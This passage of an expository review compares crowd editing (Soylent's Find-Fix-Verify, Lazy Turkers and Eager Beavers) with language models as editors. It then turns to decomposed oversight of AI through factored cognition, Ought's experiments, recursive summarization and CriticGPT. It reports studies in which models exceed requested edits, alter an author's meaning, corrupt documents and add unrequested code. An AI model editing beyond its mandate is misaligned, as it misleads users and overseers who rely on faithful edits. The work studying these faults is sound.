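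Most of the delay came from waiting for workers to accept the tasks. For Shortn, the median wait across the three stages was 18.5 minutes, while the median working time was just under two minutes. A paragraph of the most technical text took between two and eight hours. Kittur notes that researchers later cut recruitment time from minutes to seconds, for example by paying workers to stay on call. The wait therefore had more to do with the market than with the workflow, although three stages still mean three waits.

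### Edits that don't fit together

The workflow treats patches as if each could be edited without affecting the others. The mismatched cuts in the technical text were each reasonable on their own. They came from a sentence that described two fields of a computer key and named each in parentheses. One worker cut the first field's description and kept its name, while another cut the second field's name and kept its description.

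Voters couldn't prevent this, because they judged the rewrites of one patch at a time. If a paragraph has two patches with three acceptable rewrites each, and the author can also leave either patch alone, there are 16 possible versions, and with five such patches there are 1,024. So an author moving Shortn's slider may be the first person to read the version on the screen.

Kittur describes this as an important limitation. A paragraph in which one sentence has to lead into the next is hard to divide, and quality can suffer when an edit covers a large area or several related places. Some of the worst problems in a draft, such as an argument in the wrong order or a term that changes meaning halfway through, need edits like these. Ten Find workers might agree on such a problem, but no Fix worker would have permission to solve it.

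Good editors lose the most from these restrictions. The revised Soylent paper says that Find-Fix-Verify makes it difficult for a particularly skilled worker to make large changes, and that experts may find it frustrating. The restriction that keeps an Eager Beaver from rewriting the whole Steinbeck paragraph would also stop a professional editor who could have improved it, and Soylent cannot tell the two apart before they start.

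### One editor after another

A requester can also pass the whole text from one worker to the next, instead of dividing it, and hold a vote after each change. Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, tested this approach on Mechanical Turk, though with writing instead of proofreading. They had workers describe each of 30 photographs through two processes. In the sequential process, six workers in turn saw the best description so far and tried to improve it. After each attempt, five voters chose between the old version and the new one. In the parallel process, six workers each wrote a description from scratch, and voters picked the best one.

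Other workers then rated the final descriptions from 1 to 10. The sequential ones averaged 7.9 and the parallel ones 7.4, a small but statistically significant difference. The sequential descriptions were longer, at about 336 characters compared with 241, and longer descriptions tended to get higher ratings. When the researchers controlled for length, the difference disappeared. This result only weakly supports sequential proofreading, because the extra text that improves a factual description may be a fault in an edit.

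The researchers' breakdown of what workers did with the text they received is more useful for comparison:

| Change to the existing description | Share |
|---|---|
| Mainly added to the end | 31% |
| Modified or expanded it | 27% |
| Ignored it and started over | 17% |
| Mostly trimmed it | 13% |
| Made a very small change | 11% |
| Pasted loosely related text from the internet | 1% |

Very small changes included adding a word or correcting a misspelling, much like the "comradeship" edit. But the form wouldn't accept a description until the worker had changed something, so even workers who were happy with the text had to alter it. Starting over, as 17% did, was legitimate because the task was to produce the best description. In a proofreading task, it would be severe over-editing, as an Eager Beaver might do, and only the vote could stop it.

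A sequence of edits handles under-editing differently from Find-Fix-Verify. If a paragraph had ten errors and each Lazy Turker in the sequence fixed the easiest one left, the tenth would finish the job, provided that somebody could recognize the hardest errors. At eight cents per edit and four cents for each of five votes per round, ten rounds would cost $2.80. At about six minutes per wait, roughly Shortn's average per stage, the 20 waits for edits and votes would take about two hours.

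Sequential work would also reduce mismatched cuts, since the second worker would see what the first had done. But workers also see one another's mistakes. In another of Little and colleagues' experiments, workers deciphered blurred text, and those working sequentially saw earlier guesses. One passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house". An early worker read it as an offer of help, and by the eighth round the guesses read something like "Please do ask anything you need". After 16 rounds, only 30% of the words were right, although several people working alone had deciphered the passage almost perfectly.

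That passage was an unusually bad case. Across all 12 passages, the sequential process got 65% of words right and the parallel process 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, the passage shows that many readers can miss a mistake that reads fluently. The same might happen if an early editor decided that *Of Mice and Men* was a movie. Find-Fix-Verify reduces this risk by showing every Fix worker the author's original text.

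The parallel process also produced more varied work in a third experiment, on inventing company names. The average name was slightly better when workers saw earlier suggestions, but people working alone came up with the top-rated name for four of the six companies. Variety is also useful in the Fix stage, where one good rewrite in five is enough if voters can recognize it.

### Plans that can't change

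Both approaches set the order of the work before anyone has read the text. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) argues that crowdsourcing workflows constrain complex work. Bernstein had earlier helped develop one such workflow as lead author on the Soylent paper.

In Find-Fix-Verify, a Fix worker may realize that the fault is in the previous sentence, or a voter may see that every rewrite has missed the point, but neither can send the patch back. Tran-Thanh and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in BudgetFix, which never returns to an earlier stage even when that stage went wrong. They suggest allowing it to go back, but warn that this would make the process much harder to analyze. A fixed plan may be good enough for spelling and grammar, but it works poorly for a draft whose problems become clear only once somebody has started to edit it.

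### The missing comparison

Soylent's evaluation had no control group of workers who edited whole paragraphs without stages. The counts before and after Shortn's vote show what Verify achieved, but no similar comparison shows the effect of separating Find from Fix, because even the raw rewrites came from workers who had been given a patch. Bernstein and colleagues plausibly claim that combining the two stages would leave many errors untouched, and the "comradeship" edit illustrates this, but they didn't measure the difference.

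The later experiments don't fill the gap. Tran-Thanh and colleagues compared one version of Find-Fix-Verify with another. Little and colleagues compared two processes that both used votes and had no separate Find stage.

A fair comparison would also have to spend the same amount of money on each method. Crowdproof spent $3.40 on an average paragraph, enough to pay one person the federal minimum wage for 28 minutes. Someone with that much time might well have fixed more than 59% of the errors, and could have made sure that the sentences still fitted together. But the author would have depended on one stranger, who might have been a Lazy Turker or an Eager Beaver. To settle the matter, researchers would need to give the same texts to single editors at that price, to several whole-paragraph editors followed by a vote, and to Find-Fix-Verify, then count the missed errors and the needless changes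 separately.

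## Language models as editors

Studies since 2023 have found that language models both under-edit and over-edit, although researchers have measured over-editing far more often. Models aren't paid, don't tire and have no approval rate to protect, so low pay, fatigue and fear of rejection can't fully explain bad edits.

### Soylent rebuilt with models

In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rebuilt Shortn with GPT-3.5 in place of the crowd. Their version was a chain, a series of prompts in which the model's answer to one prompt becomes part of the next. The model sometimes picked out phrases that weren't in the text, or altered quotations, so the program checked for both. The researchers also worded parallel prompts differently, because the model's answers were otherwise too alike.

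On the five texts from Soylent's trial, the crowd had edited 42 phrases and 12 whole sentences. The chain edited 12 phrases and 36 whole sentences. Some of this difference may come from the design, since the researchers used the chain's shortest version for the comparison and gave deletion a separate step.

They also asked the model to shorten 100 news articles of more than 500 words. The results averaged 126 words, so the model typically cut at least three quarters of the text, whereas Soylent's crowd had cut 10–22%. This wasn't strictly over-editing, because the prompt didn't specify a length. But when the researchers did specify one, the model still did best at about 100 words and became less accurate at longer lengths. The chain was more accurate at those longer lengths but poor at drastic cuts.

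On Soylent's texts, the chain changed less than the plain prompt did and kept more of the author's voice, while the plain prompt made the writing more formal. But the chain left abrupt transitions, and shortening a news article took it an average of 127 model calls and 105 seconds, compared with one call and nine seconds for the plain prompt.

*LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 course assignment in which students rebuilt crowd workflows with an early OpenAI model. Three students chose Find-Fix-Verify. Classmates judged two of the three versions to be correct replications, and only one of the three students found that the workflow beat a single prompt. Each student was required to try only three test cases, so the results are weak evidence of how well the workflow suits models.

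One student asked the model to look for many kinds of problem at once, and it concentrated on spelling errors and missed wordy passages. The worker who corrected only "comradeship" had similarly left other problems alone, but that worker was paid a fee and the model wasn't. Another student had to tell the model to mark only passages that appeared in the text, because it tended to return heavily restructured sentences. Soylent's workers couldn't return altered passages at this step because they marked the text with a mouse.

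The same student replaced the quality vote with a step that fixed grammar, because they believed models don't vary in effort and accuracy the way people do. Wu and colleagues disagree, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a vote could still remove the bad ones.

### Voting on a model's corrections

In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) tested voting as a way to reduce over-editing, which research on grammar correction usually calls over-correction. They had a model correct each sentence eight times and kept only the edits that appeared in enough of the eight answers. They reasoned that needless edits should get fewer votes because a model can polish a sound phrase in many ways, whereas a missing article has few possible corrections.

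The table shows the number of corrections and needless changes per 100 errors for three small open models on CWEB-G, a collection of website text with few errors. These figures are calculated from the reported precision and recall. For all three models, the threshold that worked best on practice data was eight votes out of eight.

| Model | One answer: corrections | One answer: needless changes | Eight votes: corrections | Eight votes: needless changes |
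|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 64 | 153 | 52 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 249 | 33 | 54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 54 | 95 | 47 | 65 |

With a single answer, every model made more needless changes than corrections and still missed over a third of the errors. Voting removed between a third and nearly four fifths of the needless changes, but lost 7 to 28 corrections per 100 errors.

The student was therefore wrong that models don't vary. But even most of the edits that appeared in all eight answers were unnecessary. Some of these may have been acceptable corrections that the reference text didn't use. The rest look like edits the model makes consistently, which a vote among its copies can't remove.

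As with human editors, how often models over-edit depends on the text and the standard for judging edits. On JFLEG, whose references allow fluency edits, only 23–34% of the same models' changes counted as needless when each model gave one answer. The best threshold on JFLEG was only one to three votes.

Larger models over-correct too. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 4,384 sentences from a standard grammar-correction collection. When the prompt simply asked for grammar and spelling corrections, all seven over-corrected, and precision was often below 45%.

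### Light edits that change the meaning

Over-editing does more harm when it alters what the author meant. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with several kinds of request, including one for only the necessary corrections and one for grammar edits alone.

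One student argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready. The new sentence is grammatical, but it reverses the student's reason, which no longer supports the conclusion.

The models also changed the style. Even when they were asked for minimal edits, their versions had 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns than the first drafts. When the students revised their own essays, the share of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. The researchers compared the essays' overall meaning with software that places texts with similar content close together. The models moved the essays further than the students did, and mostly in the same direction.

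Conflicting instructions may explain some of the models' changes. The expert's comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, which conflicted with a request to fix only grammar. But this conflict can't explain everything, because the models' shifts in emotional language were even larger without the comments.

The students may also be an unreliable standard for how much to edit. They had the same comments but may have changed too little, as people often do with their own drafts. The study is therefore better evidence that models exceed the limits set on an edit than that the students edited the right amount.

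### Damage over many edits

A fault that is tolerable in one edit can ruin a document after twenty. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them in date order. If it did both steps perfectly, the result would match the original.

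The researchers ran ten such pairs in a row on real documents from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles and crystallography. They wrote a separate scoring program for each field, so that changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms did not lower the score but changing it to 800 grams did. They also checked that the models had attempted the edits, since a model that did nothing would otherwise have scored perfectly.

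On average, the 19 models lost half of the content after 20 edits. The three best lost about a quarter.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |

A severe failure here is a drop of at least ten points over one pair of edits. Such failures caused about 80% or more of the total damage, so a user who finds no errors in the first few edits could still lose much of the document later. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no severe failures in 62% of its runs.

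Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly altered it. These errors are closer to accidents such as *Of Mice* than to over-editing. The stronger models' errors may also be harder to notice, since a wrong number doesn't leave a gap the way a missing paragraph does.

In a basic setup, tools for reading and writing files and running code lowered the final scores of the four models tested by an average of six points, even though the tools let a model change one line without reproducing the whole document. Laban and colleagues note that a better-designed agent might do better.

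Models are also improving quickly. After 20 edits, GPT-4o scored 14.7%, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, scored 71.5%. Python code was already the exception, as 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

### Unrequested code

A programmer can run tests to see whether a code edit works, and a researcher can plant a bug whose smallest repair is known. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to repair them. About half of the repairs required changing only one token (a single word or symbol of code).

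One function needed only a one-line change. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and new handling of missing values. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version both passed all five tests. Across 50 model settings, the successful repairs changed about 20 percentage points more of the function's tokens than the smallest repair did.

The researchers classified 530 of the most excessive repairs, allowing more than one label for each. In 64%, the model added general checks or fallbacks, and in 63% it solved the whole problem again instead of repairing the existing solution. In 35%, it changed the function's output or side effects, which is the closest parallel to changing an author's meaning.

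In larger programs, models seem to over-edit less. For *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 recent models. They removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the tests. If the program still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. On average, about 11% of the code blocks in a model's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in a developer's. On a set of longer tasks, the figures were about 20% for models and 22% for developers.

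The models' small lead on SWE-bench Verified depends on which blocks the researchers counted as necessary. When they also included blocks that matched the behavior of the developer's patch, the models fell 4.5 percentage points behind. That rule favors developers, so the study doesn't settle which group over-edits more. It does show that comparing patches by size alone makes models look much worse than they are.

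The extra tests resemble an Eager Beaver's additions, but many were useful. In a sample of the patches, they caught 68% of the small bugs the researchers planted. Somebody still has to read and maintain these tests, and maintainers may not want them. The unneeded code is a clearer problem. Reviewers can't safely ignore it, because 89% of the blocks the researchers checked changed how the program behaved.

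There is less evidence about work that coding models leave unfinished. The models failed 11–36% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Goel and colleagues excluded unsuccessful patches. A failed test also doesn't show whether a patch left part of the task undone or attempted all of it and got something wrong.

### Where models' over-editing comes from

Lack of ability doesn't explain why language models over-edit code. Zhu and colleagues found the most over-editing in repairs to list slices, where models had their highest success rate, 87%. Using larger models or extra reasoning didn't reliably make the edits smaller.

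Language models probably over-correct partly because of how developers train them. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) links over-correction to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model trained this way tends to produce likely wording, so it may replace a phrase that is correct but unusual.

The examples used in later training may also matter. According to Karpo and Chernodub, developers of earlier grammar-correction systems removed error-free sentences from their training data. A system trained only on faulty sentences has no examples of leaving a sentence alone. This is similar to Soylent's rule that every worker must mark at least one passage. The developers of the best single fine-tuned model on a standard test instead gradually raised the share of training sentences that needed no change.

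Another proposed cause of over-editing is preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If raters judge only the finished text, they may prefer a polished rewrite to a careful correction, especially since they didn't write the original. Abdulhai and colleagues offer indirect support. In a separate experiment, people who relied heavily on a model to write an essay found the result less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with it as people who wrote without a model. The explanation is plausible, but neither this experiment nor the editing studies tested it.

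Better evidence exists about training that rewards only passing tests. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to repair bugs under different rewards and tested it on new kinds of bugs. When they rewarded only correct repairs, the excess change averaged 0.189, or about 19% of the tokens. When they also penalized excess changes, the average fell to 0.050, and the share of bugs repaired rose from 73.5% to 78.2%. Over-editing evidently persists when only correctness is rewarded, but the comparison doesn't show that this reward caused it.

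Their penalty works like the deduction for needless changes discussed earlier. A failed repair scored −0.2, and a successful one scored

0.1 − *e*

where *e* is the excess change. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored lower than a failure. The researchers could calculate *e* because they had planted the bugs and knew the smallest repair. For an ordinary paragraph, nobody knows the smallest good edit in advance.

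Models may also interpret a narrow request as a broader one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models behaved as if they had been asked for robust code rather than a small repair. Similarly, the worker who supplied ten adjectives may have thought the author wanted a choice. If models do misinterpret requests in this way, a clearer request should help.

### Narrower requests

A clearer request did help with code. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original as possible, the average excess change fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of bugs repaired rose by 2.3 percentage points. The excess fell by nearly half for GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, one of the heaviest over-editors, but barely changed for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits.

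In grammar correction, a similar instruction reduced over-editing but increased under-editing. Karpo and Chernodub told models to make minimal, precise edits and not to paraphrase. Recall fell by 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. For Qwen3 8B, the reported precision and recall imply the following results for every 100 errors:

| Request | Errors corrected | Errors missed | Needless changes |
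|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grammar and spelling | 47 | 53 | 57 |
| Make only minimal edits | 28 | 72 | 21 |

The instruction prevented 36 needless changes but also 19 corrections. The small rise in the F0.5 score, from 45.6 to 46.7, doesn't show how large these two effects were.

The results for code and grammar may differ because the prompt in the code experiment made clear that the function had a bug, and the instruction limited only how much to change around it. A model correcting grammar also has to decide whether each phrase is an error, and a warning against unnecessary edits makes it leave more doubtful phrases unchanged. In the earlier model of deductions and rewards, the warning acts like a larger deduction.

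Giving the models better information should reduce both faults, and examples did so to some extent. Adding eight pairs of faulty and corrected sentences to the prompt restored some of the lost recall for six of the seven models. A list of 25 types of grammatical error helped two of the three strongest models but not most of the others.

Karpo and Chernodub also found that models edited less when they received several sentences in one prompt. They had grouped sentences to save time and money, and didn't expect the corrections to improve. They suspect that the model's attention is spread more thinly, but haven't shown this. With grouping and further work on the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.3, 0.4 points below the best single fine-tuned model. F0.5 favors precision, so a model can score high and still leave many errors in the text.

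### Limits, cleanup and stages

A program can also restrict where a model may edit, as Soylent did in its Fix stage. *RevGuard* (2026) describes a system that sets the permitted changes to a document before editing begins. One model proposes the limits, another reviews them, and a fixed procedure produces the final set, which the editing model can't quietly widen. The limits can be too broad and allow unwanted changes, or too narrow and block the edit the user wanted.

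Another option is to remove needless changes afterward. Goel and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with code. In a self-audit, the model had to justify each change and drop any it couldn't justify. In pruning, a program removed each block of code and left it out if the model's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed.

| | Self-audit | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unneeded code removed | 35.5% | 67.3% |
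| Share of removals that were right | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Patches that still solved the task | 98.2% | 89.1% |

Pruning worked only on patches with suitable tests, so the columns don't cover the same patches. The two methods still present a familiar trade-off. The self-audit left most of the over-editing in place, while pruning removed more of it but broke about one patch in nine. Edits to an essay are even harder to check, because no test suite can show that deleting a sentence has left the argument intact.

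Stopping the models sooner didn't help, because most of the unneeded code was already there when their own tests first passed. The models wrote most of it as part of the repair, and very little was left over from debugging.

*Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) describes a grammar-correction method that first provokes over-correction to catch more errors, then removes the excess, which is the hard part. The researchers gave general-purpose models, including GPT-4 Turbo, both an over-corrected and an under-corrected version of each sentence and asked for a balanced one, but the models did not achieve the balance the researchers expected.

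Splitting the work into stages seems to help more when the task is small and tests can check the result. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, studied a workflow that found security flaws in web applications written by models, repaired them and tested the result, repeating these steps up to a fixed limit. Extra rounds gave clearer gains for single files than for whole projects, where results were uneven. Reports from the detection stage usually pointed to a specific location and suggested a repair, but even detailed reports didn't always lead to a program that was both secure and working.

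### Crowd workers who use models

Some crowd workers hand in text that a model wrote. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33–46% of the workers on one summarization task had used a model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, another online market, said they used models to answer open-ended questions. Workers may hide their use of models, so the true share could be higher.

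The same paper reports a survey of researchers that ran from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed some that came from models, as had 60% of those with more than five years' experience. These figures don't measure how many workers used models, and they depend on how well researchers recognize a model's writing. The most common signs were a typical AI style and unusually fast work, neither of which proves that a particular answer came from a model.

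Some requesters disable copying and pasting or warn workers not to use models. These measures can reduce model use but don't end it. When the surveyed researchers found answers they suspected came from models, 39% rejected the work and 30% took no action.

Models also change the incentives behind the two original types. In the earlier eight-cent task, an eager-looking edit took longer than a lazy one because the worker had to type each extra change. Suppose copying a paragraph into a model and pasting back the answer takes 18 seconds, or one cent's worth of time, and produces at least ten changes. If the requester still approves work by counting changes, the worker gains seven cents, compared with 6.6 cents for changing one word under the lenient standard and 5.5 cents for padding under the uncertain one.

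Workers can now produce the most heavily edited paragraph with the least effort by using a language model, so a worker with a Lazy Turker's motives may return what looks like an Eager Beaver's work. The risk of rejection for using a model could discourage this. In the example, using a model remains the worker's better choice until that risk reaches 5% under the lenient standard, or about 19% under the uncertain one.

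## Subtask workers in decomposed oversight

A bad edit to one paragraph does limited damage, but it can do more if other workers build on it without seeing how it was made, as they would in some proposals for overseeing AI. Developers train AI systems partly on people's judgments of their output. Those judgments are hard to make when the output is a summary of a whole novel, a large program or a research report that would take weeks to check. Decomposed oversight divides the work of judging such output into subtasks small enough for one worker.

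Decomposed oversight is based on an idea called factored cognition. Ought (2018), a nonprofit that ran experiments on the idea, asked whether people could answer difficult questions by splitting the thinking into small pieces, each done by someone who doesn't know the larger context. Suppose an AI system writes a long report recommending a new drug. One worker lists the claims the recommendation depends on, several others each check one claim against its source, and another combines their answers. The group may learn whether to trust the report even though nobody reads all of it.

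The workers can also be models. In a proposal called iterated amplification, a person splits a question among copies of a model, and developers train a new model to answer as the whole group would. They then repeat the process with the new model. If the splitting works badly, the resulting model will be weaker than systems trained in other ways, and developers will have a strong reason to use those instead.

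Applying the Lazy Turker and the Eager Beaver to AI oversight is an analogy that needs testing. Bernstein and colleagues made no claim about AI oversight when they described the two patterns. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans call factored cognition "superficially similar to crowdsourcing", though they consider crowdsourcing a useful source of evidence.

### The argument from crowd editing

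The argument that crowd workers' faults would also undermine decomposed oversight has four premises:

1. The scheme works only if workers do their subtasks as specified.
2. Each worker sees too little of the whole to notice that another has gone wrong.
3. Results pass upward to workers who rely on them without checking.
4. Subtask workers under-edit and over-edit much as crowd workers do.

In the drug example, the worker who combines the answers has no way to tell whether another worker under-edited or over-edited. An under-editing worker might confirm that a cited trial exists but never check its results, so the group misses evidence against the drug. An over-editing worker might shorten "may reduce symptoms in adults" to "reduces symptoms", or add a claim that the source doesn't contain.

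Errors of this kind can compound. Suppose the verdict is right only if all ten steps are right, and each step has a 70% chance of being right, as the 30% rule would suggest. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. At 80% per step, it is about 11%. A 90% chance of getting all ten right would require about 99% accuracy per step.

The chance of a perfect result depends heavily on whether errors are independent. If they cluster, so that a report tends to get either ten good steps or several bad ones, that chance could be as high as 70%. Some errors also don't change the verdict.

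Splitting the work may be worthwhile even when the success rate is low, because the alternative may be worse. EleutherAI tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on arithmetic with nested brackets. When the model worked through one step at a time, its accuracy fell from 66% with one level of nesting to 39% with two and 17% with three. When it had to answer all at once, its accuracy at the same levels was 15%, 4% and 2%.

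### Repetition and checking

The ten-step calculation assumes that nobody repeats or checks a step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) repeated the model calls at every step and completed over a million steps without an error. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Their version had 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. Each model call chose a single move, and the program kept making calls until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. It also discarded badly formatted responses, on the theory that a response with the wrong format may also have the wrong move.

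If *p* is the chance that one answer is right, and all the wrong answers are the same, the chance that the right one wins with a lead of *k* votes is

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

The table applies this to ten steps with *p* at 70%.

| Lead required | Average answers per step | One step right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 3% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 84% | 19% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 93% | 47% |
| 5 | 12.1 | 99% | 87% |

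Voting can therefore make a very unreliable process fairly reliable, but only where the right answer is the most common answer. If workers are right 40% of the time and otherwise all make the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a correct step to 23%.

The puzzle also suits voting unusually well because a program can instantly check whether two moves are identical, whereas two summaries of a chapter will almost never match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing, but their experiment required exact matches. They also knew in advance how to divide the task. They treat finding a good division as a separate, open problem, and it may be the hardest part for a report on a drug.

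A requester can use a checker instead of a vote. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models a central hub that receives every worker's output and catches a fixed share of the errors. If 30% of results are wrong and the hub catches and repairs three quarters of those, each step has a 92.5% chance of being right, and all ten have a 46% chance. The model leaves out the checker's over-editing. If the hub also spoils one good result in ten, the chance that all ten steps are right drops to 21%.

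### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought tested divided work with people before capable models were available. Goldhaber and Evans describe its relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018. In it, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Each programmer worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to somebody who had not seen the problem.

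The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. But the time was spread unevenly. Fifteen problems had five players or fewer, so the players may not have finished many of the problems they failed to solve.

The longest chain's failure is harder to excuse. Its 41 players worked for nearly seven hours in total and made good progress on their problem, but one faulty line of code survived to the end. The program was so long that players had trouble finding the fault in ten minutes. On another problem, the players' answer was marked wrong for being off by 0.00000001.

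One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Progress came when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was rarely self-contained, because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

These players left faults uncorrected, as a Lazy Turker does, but they were volunteers, so lack of effort seems an unlikely cause. The experiment supports the premise that workers with a narrow view miss one another's errors. It doesn't measure how much the narrow view hurts performance, because Goldhaber and Evans had no control group of people working alone. Goldhaber later said he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame. Players also worked one after another in a shared document, whereas most proposals for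 factored cognition use a tree of separate subtasks.

### Judging an argument in pieces

The later *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) came closer to oversight. It tested whether judges who each saw one step of an argument could tell whether its conclusion was true. An expert read a Roger Ebert movie review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether true or false, using subclaims and quotes. A second expert added quotes against it.

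At least four judges rated each step of the argument without seeing the other steps. One judge might see a subclaim and its quotes, while another might see the main claim and its subclaims. The program accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotes | Claim, subclaims and quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
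| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Correct verdicts | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The judges accepted few false claims but rejected more than half of the true ones. Even this result looks better than it should, because the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing the data. With a different cutoff, which the researchers used to study mistakes, the judges accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones, little better than chance. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Longer arguments with subclaims were not clearly better than shorter ones.

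In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that he was excited to see it spread, but not that he was excited because of its politics. He was excited by its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could see the gap but had no way to point it out, because he or she could answer only with quotes from the review.

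This is in effect under-editing, since the judges' job was to find the weak step. The cause seems to be less laziness than the difficulty of noticing what is missing, and Ought proposes simpler steps and rebuttals in the expert's own words. Lack of context also caused problems. Quotes that called a film's activists "kids" and "brats" seemed to support the false claim that they were in high school. The rest of the review made it clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered.

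The weakest-link rule also changes how errors compound. If a claim has ten steps and judges assess each one correctly 70% of the time, they will accept a true claim only 3% of the time. They will accept a false claim with one flawed step about 1% of the time, because they must miss the flaw and approve all nine sound steps. Such a system would be safe but useless, because it would reject nearly everything. Ought cared most about avoiding false acceptances, so it had reason to prefer false rejections, but an overseer who rejects most good work will soon face pressure to relax the rule.

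### Summaries of summaries

Ought's judges only rated claims, so they couldn't add anything, but workers who write text can also pass on added or altered claims. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes training GPT-3 to summarize short sections of a novel, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People supervised the training without reading the books. They compared each summary only with the text the model had been given, which might itself be a set of summaries. Having them read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per training example.

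To test the result, the researchers had two people read each of 40 popular new books and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average they were much better than the model's. The model's summaries of whole books also got lower ratings than its work on any of the subtasks, which the researchers attribute to errors accumulating from one level to the next.

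Some of the errors could not be detected from within a subtask. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given too little of the chapter to make this clear and wrote "her hand in marriage". A person checking the summary against the same passage might well have approved it, and the model at the next level would receive only the marriage proposal. The error is closer to that of the worker who turned Steinbeck's novel into a movie than to an Eager Beaver's over-editing, since nothing suggests that the model was adding extra help.

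Evidence can also disappear without anybody making a mistake, in which case asking each worker to try harder wouldn't help. Wu and colleagues give the example of small details that together reveal growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the summary of the whole book misses a major theme.

The researchers gave the model summaries of earlier sections as context. They also kept every intermediate summary, so a person could trace a suspicious statement back to the original page, which is difficult when one model does everything at once. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, but current models can read an entire novel, so nobody would need to divide this task today. The same difficulty remains for anything too large for one model to read or one person to check.

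### Critics that miss bugs or invent them

An overseer can also have a model do the checking. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and a program written to answer it, then lists the program's faults. To get programs with known faults, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe them. They also had experienced contractors review code without help, typically for about 50 minutes per program.

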